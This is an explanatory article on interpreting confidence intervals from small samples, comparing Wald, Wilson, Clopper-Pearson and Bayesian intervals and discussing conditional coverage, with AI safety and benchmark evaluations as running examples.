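# Interpreting confidence intervals from few trials: guaranteed coverage and the probability to bet on

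## What does a 95% confidence interval promise?

A confidence interval is a range of values computed from a sample to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average income of a city or the share of patients who respond to a drug. Each interval has a confidence level, most often 95%. Jerzy Neyman developed the theory in the 1930s as part of a larger body of work. According to *Jerzy Neyman* (Lehmann, 1994), that work became the dominant approach to theoretical statistics in the following decades. Researchers now report confidence intervals in medicine, psychology, opinion polling and the testing of AI systems.

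The 95% means that, over many data sets, at least 95% of the intervals the method produces contain the true value. Many readers take it to be the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, but Neyman's theory doesn't give that probability. For one interval from a small sample, a sensible probability can be much higher or lower than 95%.

### One failure in 20 trials

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI model shows some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a request it should refuse. The evaluator runs a safety test of 20 trials. Each trial is one attempt, for example a single prompt or agent run, and is scored as a failure or not. One of the 20 trials is a failure.

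The evaluator is after the failure rate, written θ (theta): the unknown probability that a single trial shows the unwanted behaviour. The observed share is 5%, but θ need not be. To connect the two, statisticians usually assume the binomial model, in which every trial has the same failure rate and no trial's outcome affects another's. The probability of x failures in n trials is then

P(X = x | θ) = C(n, x) · θ^x · (1 − θ)^(n − x),

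where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n trials fail. If θ is 5%, exactly 1 failure in 20 trials turns up with probability 0.38. If θ is 1%, the probability is 0.17, and if θ is 20% it is 0.06. So quite different failure rates could have led to this result. These figures are probabilities of the data at an assumed rate, and they are not yet probabilities of the rates themselves.

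A confidence procedure is a rule that turns any data set into an interval. With 20 trials, the number of failures can be anything from 0 to 20, so the procedure amounts to a list of 21 intervals. The evaluator could write down this list before running any trials. The observed interval is the entry for the observed number of failures. In one standard procedure, the entry for 1 failure runs from about 0.1% to 24.9%.

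Coverage is the probability that the procedure's interval contains the true rate, with that rate held fixed. To find it, pick a value of θ, go down the list of 21 intervals, mark the ones that contain θ, and add up the probabilities of the counts that lead to them. In symbols, with L(X) and U(X) for the lower and upper ends of the interval,

coverage(θ) = P( L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ ).

A procedure has a confidence level of 95% if its coverage is at least 0.95 for every fixed θ between 0 and 1. The guarantee has to hold at every rate to be of much use, because the evaluator does not know θ. Neyman defined the level as exactly 95%, but Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) note in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that the modern definition allows "at least". Counts of failures need the looser definition because a list of only 21 intervals cannot have coverage of exactly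 0.95 at every rate.

In the coverage formula, the count of failures X is random, and so are the two ends of the interval, because they depend on X. The rate θ is fixed.

### Neyman's answer for the interval in hand

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) treats the true value as a constant. In his theory, only a quantity that varies with the outcome of a random experiment can have a probability between 0 and 1. His example of a constant is the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know that digit, but no random experiment decides it, so the probability that it lies in any given range is either 0 or 1. He therefore soon drops the request that most people would make, which is to find limits that contain the true value with high probability, given the data.

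Neyman therefore attaches the probability to the limits instead, before the data arrive. In his routine, the statistician performs the experiment, calculates the two limits, and states that the true value lies between them. At a 99% confidence level, a statistician who always does this will be right in about 99% of cases in the long run. The guarantee holds across the whole run even if, as Neyman imagines, it consists of a thousand estimation problems, each with a different unknown and a different kind of data. An evaluator could claim the same for a career of safety tests on different models, provided that, as Neyman states explicitly, the statistician is certain of the form of the probability law, which here means the binomial model.

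Neyman then supposes that the sample is already drawn and the limits have come out as 1 and 2. He asks whether the probability that the true value lies between 1 and 2 equals the confidence level, and his answer is "obviously in the negative". By the same reasoning, the evaluator's range of 0.1% to 24.9% either contains the failure rate or does not, and the 95% describes the procedure that produced the range.

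Neyman explains the point with a casino. The owner designs a game in which the bank wins with the same probability whatever the gambler bets on. The gambler's choice stands for the unknown true value, and a win for the bank stands for a correct statement. The owner can predict how often the bank will win over many games. But once the roulette ball has stopped, knowing where it landed does not help the owner guess how the gambler bet. In the same way, Neyman says, his theory cannot be used to work out where the true value is from a sample already drawn.

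Neyman's "no" is a result within one theory of probability, so it is a narrower claim than it sounds. In a footnote he grants that several theories of probability may be legitimate at once, as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry are, and he mentions that in Harold Jeffreys's theory earlier knowledge can give a constant a probability strictly between 0 and 1. He also did not offer the interval as a guide to belief. In a later paper of 1941, which Morey and colleagues quote, he says that the user decides to behave as if the true value were in the interval, and that this decision does not involve any belief about the value.

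### The price of a ticket

"Either 0 or 1" is not much help to someone deciding whether to release the model after 20 trials. A bet can define the probability they need. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the failure rate lies between 0.1% and 24.9%, and nothing otherwise. A person's betting price is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, and it expresses their probability that the failure rate is in that range. Someone whose price is 0.80 but who pays 0.95 expects to lose 0.15 per ticket.

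Settling a bet on whether the interval contains the true rate would require knowing that rate or, in practice, running many thousands more trials. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, compare a computed interval to a ticket in a raffle whose draw is endlessly postponed, or to a scratch card that nobody can scratch. The comparison is apt, but we can still assign a probability to an unscratched card winning, and likewise to the interval containing the true rate.

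Coverage does justify paying 0.95 for a different ticket, one that the evaluator buys before the test and that pays 1 if the resulting interval contains θ. The evaluator's average gain is coverage(θ) − 0.95, which is at least zero for every θ, so the evaluator needs no opinion about the model. After the test, the evaluator knows that there was 1 failure and that the interval is 0.1% to 24.9%. Should the evaluator still pay 0.95?

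When Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered aloud whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". According to Morey and colleagues, he argued that once we have the data, we know only that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened. To decide which is more likely, we have to judge how likely the various possible true values were before we had the data.

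Bayesian statistics builds on that judgement. The prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible failure rates before seeing the data. Multiplying each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed data at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which is the person's set of probabilities after seeing the data. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior probability, so 0.95 is the right price for a ticket on that interval for anyone who accepts the prior and the binomial model.

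Neyman knew this approach and called it theoretically perfect, but thought it usable only in exceptional cases. He argued that unknown quantities are seldom random variables in his sense, and that when they are, the statistician usually does not know the prior. The confidence procedure uses no prior, so its guarantee does not provide what Bowley wanted, a probability to bet on.

### How students and researchers read the interval

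Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested how well students and researchers distinguish the two ideas. They gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students in Amsterdam who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students who had, and 120 researchers (doctoral students and faculty) at three Dutch universities. In it, a fictitious professor reports that the 95% confidence interval for a mean ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents marked six statements true or false, where "false" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false, but had told respondents that all, several or none might be correct.

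| Statement (shortened) | First-years marking it true | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The probability that the mean exceeds 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| 2. The probability that the mean equals 0 is below 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| 3. The hypothesis that the mean equals 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| 4. The mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
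| 5. We can be 95% confident that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| 6. Over repeated experiments, the mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

First-years accepted 3.51 of the six statements on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 8 first-years, 3 researchers and none of the master's students rejected all six. The number of statements accepted had almost no correlation with self-rated statistical experience (0.04).

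Statement 6 is the closest to Neyman's definition, but it wrongly applies the 95% to the observed interval instead of the procedure. Over repeated experiments the intervals vary and 95% of them contain the mean, which is fixed and does not move in and out of the range from 0.1 to 0.4. In *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals*, Andrew Gelman illustrates the mistake with an analogy. If events in 1860 had been slightly different, Stephen Douglas could have become the 16th president. The 16th president was Abraham Lincoln, but it does not follow that Douglas could have become Abraham Lincoln.

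Statements 4 and 5 are more contentious. Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, replied that some of the statements are acceptable under other common meanings of "probability". They conceded that statement 4 conflicts with a strict frequentist view, which treats the interval as an isolated case. But a respondent may have been thinking of the interval as one draw from a long run of intervals, 95% of which contain the mean. Miller and Ulrich also pointed to textbooks by well-known statisticians with wording close to statement 5. A commenter under Gelman's post *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals* (2014) noted that an introductory text by Freedman, Pisani and Purves deliberately uses "confident" to remind students that the chances are in the sampling procedure. Gelman argued there that "we can be 95% confident" does no harm in many simple problems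 but fails as a general rule.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana defend a similar reading and also criticize the survey's design. They argue that because every statement was false and respondents could not answer "I don't know", the survey could not distinguish guessing from a mistaken theory. The results partly support this criticism. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six about 2% of the time, which is close to what the first-year students did. Guessing does not explain why 86% of researchers accepted statement 3, though the meaning of that statement depends on how a reader interprets "likely".

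When García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana repeated the survey in Madrid, they added two statements they considered correct. One was that a person who claims the mean lies inside the professor's range is correct with probability 0.95. The 313 first-years accepted the original and the added statements about equally often. The 158 master's students accepted the added ones somewhat more often, and the difference grew when the analysis excluded answers they would rather not have given. This is some evidence of real but limited knowledge, since 18 of the 144 students asked to mark such answers marked all eight and only 15 marked none. It also counts as knowledge only if the added statements are correct. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, object that the statement about probability 0.95 assigns a probability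 to a fixed quantity after the interval is known, which Neyman ruled out. They review about 12 studies of confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants, and find misreadings in every group, including experienced researchers. The disagreement over wording casts doubt on the exact error rates, but hardly on the general finding that people misread confidence intervals.

None of this sets a price for the evaluator's ticket. The survey scored statement 4 by whether it follows logically from the professor's report, and it does not. A person could still have good reasons, beyond the definition of a confidence interval, for paying 0.95. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied to Miller and Ulrich in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. They accept that the long-run reading is correct, but say that it only restates the definition and implies nothing about where the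 true value lies. One observed interval belongs to many possible long runs with different success rates, and the definition does not determine which rate should set the price. They conclude that any single probability for the observed interval has to rest on something other than long-run frequency.

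## Do intervals from few trials keep the promise?

With few trials, the best-known procedure for proportions falls far short of its stated 95% coverage. Others come close at most failure rates, and one reaches at least 95% at every rate but gives wider intervals. For a test of 20 trials, an evaluator can calculate each procedure's coverage exactly.

### Five ways to build the interval

The most common choice is the Wald interval, which relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem implies that over many large data sets the observed share of failures, p̂, varies around θ in roughly the shape of a normal (bell) curve, with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/n). A normal quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. Since θ is unknown, the Wald method puts the observed share in its place:

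p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ).

For 1 failure in 20 trials, this is 5% plus or minus 9.6 percentage points, or −4.6% to 14.6%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the normal curve evidently fits badly here. With no failures in 20 trials, the interval is 0% to 0%, as if the trials had proved that the model never fails.

The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with resampling. A computer draws 20 results at random from the 20 recorded ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and calculates the share of failures. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the shares forms the interval. For 1 failure in 20, the interval is 0% to 15%. If none of the 20 trials failed, every resample also has no failures, so the interval again has zero width.

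The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, keeps the normal curve but does not substitute p̂ for θ. It contains every rate θ that is within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share, using the standard deviation that belongs to that θ. Take a candidate rate of 20%. Its standard deviation with 20 trials is 8.9 points, so an observed share of 5% is 1.7 standard deviations away, and 20% stays in the interval. At 25% the distance is 2.1 standard deviations, so 25% is out. Solving for the two rates at a distance of exactly z = 1.96 gives

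( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

which is 0.9% to 23.6% for 1 failure in 20.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal curve. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the probability of 1 or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the probability of 1 or more failures is 2.5%. This gives the range quoted earlier, 0.1% to 24.9%.

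The fifth method is Bayesian. If the prior spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, the posterior after x failures in n trials is a beta distribution (a standard family of curves on that range) with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a credible interval, in this case 1.2% to 23.8%. The Jeffreys prior, a popular alternative, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 and produces an interval of 0.5% to 21.1%. Both priors are conventions and are not based on what an evaluator knows about a particular model.

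### Coverage when the true rate is 5%

Suppose the true failure rate is 5%. The table shows how likely each count of failures is at that rate and the intervals that three of the methods give for that count. An asterisk marks an interval that does not contain 5%.

| Failures in 20 | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% to 0% * | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
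| 1 | 37.7% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 2 | 18.9% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 3 | 6.0% | −0.6% to 30.6% | 5.2% to 36.0% * | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2.5% to 37.5% | 8.1% to 41.6% * | 5.7% to 43.7% * |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | * | * | * |
| **Coverage** | | **63.9%** | **92.5%** | **98.4%** |

The Wald interval contains 5% only for counts of 1 to 4, which have a combined probability of about 64%. Almost all of the shortfall comes from runs with a count of 0, which occur 36% of the time and give an interval of zero width that contains only 0. The bootstrap interval contains 5% for the same four counts, so its coverage is also about 64%. The uniform-prior interval contains 5% for the same counts as the Wilson interval, so both have coverage of 92.5%.

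Clopper-Pearson coverage is above 95% by design. Whatever the true rate, the interval misses it only when the number of failures is so high or so low that a count at least that extreme has a probability below 2.5%, so the two kinds of miss together have a probability below 5%. With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, misses are much rarer. No count is low enough to cause a miss, because even 0 failures is a common result. Getting 3 or more failures has a probability of 7.5%, so the interval still includes the true rate when there are 3. It misses only when there are 4 or more, which has a probability of 1.6%.

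Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the Wald interval's exact coverage for many sample sizes and found that it improves slowly and erratically as trials are added. At a true rate of 50%, where the normal curve fits best, coverage is 95.1% with 17 trials but only 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% with 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% with 592. It drops because the interval for 1 failure shrinks as the number of trials grows, and from 592 trials on its upper end is below 0.5%, so every test with exactly 1 failure misses the true rate.

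Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if nθ and n(1 − θ) are both at least 5, but an evaluator cannot check this without knowing θ. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can fall to about 87.5% in very large tests even when the condition holds. Raising the confidence level does not solve the problem. With 20 trials, the 99% Wald interval has coverage below 99% for every θ, and its average coverage is 88.3%.

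### Why counts cannot give exactly 95%

The coverages of 92.5% and 98.4% differ from 95% because coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses an endpoint of one of the listed intervals, not because the formulas are flawed. In the table, the Wilson interval for 3 failures begins at 5.24%. It misses a true rate of 5.2%, where coverage is 91.7%, but contains a true rate of 5.3%, where coverage is 98.1%.

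Between jumps, coverage is the sum of the probabilities of a fixed set of counts. That sum changes with θ unless the set includes all 21 counts, which gives 100% coverage, or none, which gives 0%. So no list of intervals can hold coverage at exactly 95% over even a short range of rates. Brown and colleagues note that only a randomised procedure, in which the interval also depends on an extra chance draw, could do so. Two evaluators who both saw 1 failure in 20 trials could then report different intervals, which would be hard to defend in a safety report.

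The coverage of a fixed list of intervals must therefore either stay at or above 95% at every true success rate, as with Clopper-Pearson, or be above 95% at some rates and below it at others, as with Wilson.

### Simulated AI evaluations

AI benchmarks raise the same problem, with right and wrong answers in place of failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the central limit theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 data sets at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

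Wald and bootstrap intervals had coverage below the stated level, with the largest shortfall in the smallest tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues also computed intervals for real models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width. Bowyer and colleagues chose not to name a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, because the answer depends on the setting. The erratic figures from Brown and colleagues support that decision.

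In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a similar comparison to choose default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations used 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 data sets for each combination of pass rate and sample size.

| Method | Coverage, 15 trials | Coverage, 50 trials | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
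|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The lowest coverage comes from the worst single combination of pass rate and sample size. Tests with no failures can explain a value near 17%. With 10 trials and a failure rate of 2%, about 82% of tests have no failures, so Wald coverage cannot exceed 18%. By 100 trials, average coverage for the Wald and bootstrap intervals had risen only to about 91%. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items and makes Wilson the default for right-or-wrong data. The Jeffreys interval performed about equally well, but Arawjo chose Wilson over it mainly to keep the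 package's methods frequentist.

The package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo describes this as a cutoff below which the package makes no guarantees. The cutoff is loosely based on simulations of significance tests and on another study's finding that corrections for AI judges work poorly with very few human labels. Confidence intervals can still be valid below it. Clopper-Pearson coverage is at least 95% even with 5 trials, but 1 failure in 5 gives an interval from 0.5% to 71.6%, which rules out very little.

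### When trials fail together

All of these coverage figures are calculated for independent trials, which many benchmarks don't have. A reading test may include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to get all of them wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which each group of questions had its own accuracy, varying around the model's overall accuracy. In small tests, the Wald interval had the wrong coverage even with clustered standard errors, a common correction for grouped data. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which treat the questions as independent, also had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every test size. This method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. It also did well when the true accuracies followed other distributions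 or were fixed, although in the fixed-accuracy checks the strength of the grouping still came from the distribution it assumed.

In an extreme case, grouping can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the 20 trials are 4 prompts run 5 times each, and the model fails either all five runs of a prompt or none. If it fails on 30% of prompts in the long run, 24% of tests have no failures, and their Clopper-Pearson intervals end at 16.8%, below the true rate. When the model fails on 3 or 4 of the prompts, the interval lies entirely above 30%. Coverage is 68%, because the evaluator really has 4 trials and has analysed them as 20.

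### Average coverage and guaranteed coverage

Even for independent trials, "95% coverage" can mean either the promised coverage of at least 95% at each possible failure rate or 95% coverage on average over many true rates. In an average, an excess at one rate can offset a shortfall at another. The main results of both simulation studies are averages.

The uniform-prior interval's average coverage in the simulation had to be 95%, whatever the size of the test, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval takes as its prior. Among simulated tests with a given number of right answers, the true accuracies therefore follow the posterior for that number, and the credible interval holds 95% of that posterior by definition. Coverage at a particular failure rate can still differ from 95%. With 20 trials, for example, the uniform-prior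 interval for 1 failure starts at 1.2%. If the true failure rate is 1.1%, only runs with no failures give an interval that contains it, and coverage is 80%.

In further checks, Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from narrower distributions and found that the uniform-prior intervals were too wide in small tests. They also fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each, and the methods compared much as they had before. These checks make the recommendation more credible, but testing three fixed accuracies cannot establish guaranteed coverage at every accuracy.

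Average coverage also depends on which true rates are included. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, analyse it relative to a chosen distribution of true rates. In Arawjo's results with 15 trials, the Wald interval averaged 69% coverage over the 12 simulated pass rates but 85% on small samples from real benchmarks, where the score on the full benchmark served as the true rate. The simulated average is lower probably because 7 of the 12 rates are within 10 points of 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval performs worst. For a safety evaluator whose models seldom fail, coverage is likely to be closer to 69%, or even lower.

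Arawjo's column of lowest coverage comes closer to a guarantee, but it includes only the failure rates in the simulation. The Wilson interval's coverage is lowest at a failure rate of roughly 0.18 divided by the number of trials. With 20 trials, that rate is 0.88%, just below the lower end of the interval for 1 failure, and coverage there is 84%. For every sample size in Arawjo's table, the rate with the lowest coverage is below 2%, the lowest rate simulated, so the figure of 90.8% overstates the worst-case coverage.

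### Wilson or Clopper-Pearson?

Most of the statisticians who compare the two intervals recommend Wilson. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative", and for 40 trials or fewer they recommend Wilson or Jeffreys. Agresti and Coull (2001), in a published *Comment* on their article, write that Clopper-Pearson, though seemingly the gold standard, is too conservative because counts are discrete. They prefer Wilson for statistical practice. They object that Clopper-Pearson's coverage is well above 95%, which makes the interval wider than it needs to be for coverage to average 95%. The extra width is modest. For 1 failure in 20, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 2 percentage points wider than the Wilson interval, and in Arawjo's simulations it was about 10% wider on average.

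The case for Clopper-Pearson is that it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so the guarantee does not depend on the mix of rates. Brown and colleagues make an exception to their advice for users who insist on this guarantee, though they add that narrower intervals also provide it. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of coverage a user needs. Someone who reports hundreds of benchmark scores, with true accuracies spread widely between 0 and 1, can reasonably accept average coverage. A developer who tests one model and must defend the result to critics who may assume any failure rate has more reason to want the guarantee.

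A ticket bought before the test pays 1 if the 95% interval turns out to contain the true rate. Under the binomial model, a buyer who pays 0.95 for a ticket on the Clopper-Pearson interval won't lose money on average, whatever the true rate is. With the Wilson interval and 20 trials, the same buyer would lose about 0.11 per ticket on average if the true rate were 0.88%.

For safety work, though, the direction of the misses also matters. When the true rate is 0.88% and the Wilson interval misses it, the whole interval lies above the true rate, so the evaluator overestimates the danger. Misses where the whole interval lies below the true rate occur at a rate much closer to the intended 2.5%, for example about 3.2% of the time when the true rate is 23.7%. The Wilson interval therefore suits an evaluator who mainly worries about high failure rates better than the 84% figure suggests.

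There are also compromises. Brown and colleagues remove the deep dips by lowering the bottom end of the Wilson interval for very small counts. For 1 failure in 20, the bottom end drops from 0.9% to about 0.3%. Agresti and Coull favour mid-P, a version of Clopper-Pearson that includes only half the probability of the observed count when calculating each end. For 1 failure in 20, it gives about 0.25% to 22.3%, which is slightly narrower than the Wilson interval, but it no longer has the strict guarantee.

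## Why might 95% be the wrong probability for the interval in hand?

For 1 failure in 20 trials, the Clopper-Pearson procedure gives an interval of 0.1% to 24.9%. A simple argument seems to set the price of a ticket on it:

1. At least 95% of the intervals that the procedure produces contain the true failure rate.
2. The procedure produced this interval.
3. So the probability that this interval contains the true failure rate is at least 95%.

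Both premises are true if the binomial model is right, but the conclusion does not follow from them, as Neyman warned. Morey and colleagues call this inference the "fundamental confidence fallacy". One of their examples is a passage by Masson and Loftus, who write that the probability is 95% "in the absence of any other information". That condition matters because anyone who has computed an interval has also seen the data.

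### From a long run to a single case

Philosophers call the step from a frequency to a single case "direct inference". Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates it with a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas and we know nothing else about Flint, 5% is a reasonable probability that Flint has fleas. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors reason like this, so the step is not a mistake in general.

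It fails when we know more. Flint is a dachshund, and if 20% of dachshunds have fleas, 5% is no longer a sensible answer. Flint is also a small dog and a brown dog, and fleas may be more or less common in each of these classes. Deciding which class to use is the reference class problem. The classic advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class whose frequency we know reliably.

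Sometimes that advice gives no answer. In another of Thorn's examples, 60% of small dogs live to twelve but only 40% of boarhounds do. Flint is both, and neither class contains the other. Thorn suggests that we can then conclude only that Flint's probability of living to twelve is between 40% and 60%. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that giving up frequencies doesn't avoid the problem, because other interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, have their own versions of it.

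The widest class a confidence interval belongs to is all the intervals its procedure produces, and 95% of those contain the true value. The data may also put the interval in a narrower class, such as the intervals from tests that share some visible feature. The proportion of intervals in that narrower class that contain the true value is called conditional coverage. If we can calculate conditional coverage without knowing the true value, and it differs from 95%, the simple argument fails for the same reason that 5% fails for Flint.

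### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues adapt an example that statisticians have discussed since 1939. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, at an unknown position θ. Two bubbles rise, each from a random point along the hull, and the rescuers use the stretch between them as their interval for the hatch's position.

This is a 50% confidence procedure because each bubble is equally likely to come from the front or the back half of the hull. Both come from the front a quarter of the time and both from the back another quarter, and in those cases the interval misses the hatch. In the remaining half of cases, one bubble comes from each side of the hatch, so the interval contains it.

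Now suppose the rescuers see that the bubbles are d metres apart, with d less than 5. The left-hand bubble must be at least d metres short of the right-hand end of the hull, to leave room for the other one. That gives it 10 − d metres of possible positions, all equally likely. The interval contains the hatch only if the left-hand bubble is at most d metres to the left of the hatch, which accounts for d of those metres. So

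conditional coverage = d / (10 − d).

If the bubbles are 5 metres apart or more, they must come from opposite halves of the hull, so the interval is certain to contain the hatch.

| Distance between bubbles | Stretch where the hatch could be | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 5% |
| 1 m | 9 m | 11% |
| 2 m | 8 m | 25% |
| 4 m | 6 m | 67% |
| 5 m | 5 m | 100% |
| 9 m | 1 m | 100% |

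The overall figure of 50% is still correct. The bubbles are at least 5 metres apart a quarter of the time, and the interval is then always correct. In the other cases, it is correct a third of the time on average. But the rescuers can see the distance between the bubbles, and the formula holds wherever the hatch is. When the bubbles are 1 metre apart, someone who pays 0.50 for a ticket on the interval pays more than four times its average payout in such cases.

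The rescuers could also choose other 50% procedures, and Morey and colleagues show that giving each resulting interval a 50% probability leads to a contradiction. With bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres on the ship's scale, one procedure gives an interval from 1 to 1.5 metres and another gives about −0.2 to 2.7 metres. If both intervals had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, there would be no chance that it lay in the longer interval but outside the shorter one, even though the data don't rule out those positions.

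### A coin toss decides the number of trials

Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, imagined a random device that chooses between a precise and an imprecise source of measurements. Later writers usually describe the sources as two instruments. The researcher knows which one produced the reading.

A safety test can have the same structure. An evaluator tosses a fair coin and runs 1,000 trials if it lands heads and 10 if it lands tails. The obvious procedure is to report a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval either way, but the evaluator could instead report a 99% interval after heads and a 91% interval after tails. This is also a 95% procedure by definition, because its coverage averaged over the toss is at least 95%, the average of 99% and 91%, at every failure rate.

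The uneven version also gives shorter intervals on average. If 20% of the trials fail, the interval from 10 trials shrinks from about 53 percentage points to 48, while the interval from 1,000 trials grows from 5.1 to 6.6, so the average width falls from about 29 points to 27. An evaluator who wanted the shortest average width at a 95% level would have a reason to prefer the uneven version.

But an evaluator whose coin landed tails has an interval with guaranteed coverage of 91%. The advertised 95% relies on 1,000-trial tests that nobody ran. A coin is an artificial way to choose a test's size, but a budget cut or a server failure could also determine it, as long as the timing is unrelated to the model's failures.

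Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, works through a similar trade with two instruments, one a hundred times as precise as the other. Lowering coverage to 90% for the poor instrument and raising it to almost 100% for the good one cuts the average interval length by about 15%. Fraser compares this to a consultant who advertises shorter 95% intervals than competitors do. The consultant does this by giving overconfident intervals to the clients with the worst instruments.

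Cox accepted such procedures when the aim is a rule with certain long-run properties, but considered them "surely no good" when the aim is to say "what we can learn from the data that we have". The remedy is to compare the data only with other possible data that match them in every feature that carries no information about the unknown value. Statisticians call such a feature an ancillary statistic. The coin toss is one, since heads is equally likely whatever the failure rate, and the distance between the bubbles is another.

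### Limits on quantities that cannot be negative

The problem also arises in particle physics, where researchers often measure a quantity that cannot be negative, such as the rate of a rare process, with an instrument whose random error can push the reading below zero. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) examines the traditional 95% upper limit for such a quantity. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is the reading plus 1.64.

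For a reading of 3, the limit is 4.64, which seems sensible. For a reading of −1.6, the physicist would report that the quantity is between 0 and 0.04, although the instrument's typical error is 25 times the width of that range. For a reading of −2, the limit is −0.36. No possible value is that low, so the interval is empty.

Coverage is nevertheless exactly 95% at every true value. If the true value is 0, readings fall below −1.64 5% of the time, and the resulting empty intervals are the only misses. A physicist who gets an empty interval knows that it is a miss. The trouble extends to intervals that are not empty. Among all negative readings, coverage is 90% if the true value is 0 and about 68% if it is 1, and it keeps falling as the true value rises. So a physicist who sees a negative reading knows that coverage among such readings is at most 90%, whatever the true value is.

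An AI evaluation can run into this when its scoring has a known error rate. Suppose an automatic judge catches every real failure but also flags 10% of harmless outputs. A model that never fails should then get about 10 flags in 100 trials. If the judge flags only 5, the 95% upper limit on the share of flagged outputs is 10.2%. Subtracting the false alarms leaves an upper limit of about 0.25% on the failure rate. One hundred trials can't support a limit that low. Even with a perfect judge, a model with a 1% failure rate would have no failures in 100 trials 37% of the time. With 3 flags, the upper limit on flagged outputs is 7.6%, which is below the 10% expected from false alarms alone, so the interval for the failure rate is empty.

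### Short intervals and precise knowledge

In these cases the interval is short because the data were unusual, but a reader could easily take its length as a sign of accurate measurement. Morey and colleagues call this mistake the "precision fallacy". In the submarine example, bubbles half a metre apart give a half-metre interval, although the hatch could be anywhere in a 9.5-metre stretch. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the interval is 9 metres long, but the hatch must lie within a 1-metre stretch.

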